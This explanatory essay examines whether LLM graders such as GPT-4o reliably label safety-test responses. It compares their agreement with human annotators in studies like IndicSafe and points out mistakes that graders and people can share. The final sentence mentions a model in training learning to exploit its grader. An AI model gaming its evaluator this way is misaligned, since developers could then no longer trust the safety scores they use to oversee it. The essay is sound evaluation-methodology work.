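*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested the safety of ten models in 12 South Asian languages, using GPT-4o to label 60,000 responses as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. To check GPT-4o's labels, 18 bilingual annotators labelled a sample of 3,000 responses. The sample was balanced across languages, types of harm and models, and a senior reviewer settled its final labels.

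GPT-4o agreed with the annotators almost as much as they agreed with each other. Its average kappa with them was 0.64, and the annotators' kappa with one another was 0.67, so a much higher score for GPT-4o would have been surprising. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full set, a kappa of 0.64 means that GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed on roughly 24 per cent of responses.

By comparison, DeepSeek's researchers report over 95 per cent agreement between GPT-4o and people on a sample of their own safety tests. With R1's mix of labels, that would correspond to a kappa of about 0.89. They don't give the sample size, and their grader had a specialised prompt for each type of harm, so the two results don't show how well GPT-4o would do on a new task.

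A kappa of 0.64 may be good enough for comparing average scores but too low for other uses, such as measuring consistency across languages. The headline result of *IndicSafe* is that only 12.8 per cent of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages. If a model's responses deserved the same label in every language, and the judge, GPT-4o, was right 90 per cent of the time with independent errors, all 12 labels would match for only about 28 per cent of prompts. Some of the inconsistency may therefore come from the judge rather than the models.

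Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also calculated a weighted kappa, which treats confusing "unsafe" with "ambiguous" as a smaller disagreement than confusing it with "safe". It was 0.67, and they conclude that many disagreements were about borderline cases. But a grader could get the same score by leaning towards "safe" in every close case. A table of how often GPT-4o mistook each label for another would show whether it did this.

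### Why people and graders can share mistakes

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a grader is right. The *IndicSafe* annotators worked from guidelines that mirrored GPT-4o's instructions. This is sensible for testing whether GPT-4o applies the rules as people do, but if the rules leave out a type of harm, the annotators and GPT-4o will both miss it, and their shared mistake will raise the agreement score.

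Annotators and graders can also have the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose 5 of 100 test responses contain a wrong medicine dose, and neither the annotators nor the grader detects the error. They could agree on all 100 labels and still pass five dangerous responses. DeepSeek-V3's instruction to write its own answer first wouldn't help if the grader's answer contained the same wrong dose, because the grader would then rate the response that repeated the error higher.

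A grader may also make the same errors as the models it assesses. The two judges in *Chain of Risk* were among the 15 models tested. Li and colleagues checked them against three people and found that the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. The 1,600 scores in this check came from only 80 samples, each scored under 20 principles. If most of those scores were low, as in the main study, high agreement would have been easy to reach.

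Mu and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their automatic evaluation, which used the same propositions as the training. Their human evaluation reduces this concern because it ranked the three models in the same order for overall balance. But the evaluators were team members who knew the policy well, so they could check whether the model followed it, not whether the policy was right.

A better check would include errors that don't depend on the guideline. A pharmacist could plant wrong doses in otherwise good responses, and the developer could count how many the grader catches. People who haven't seen the grader's instructions could label another sample and describe any harm they notice in their own words. The developer should repeat both checks during training, because a model that learns to exploit the grader will start making mistakes the original test set didn't contain.
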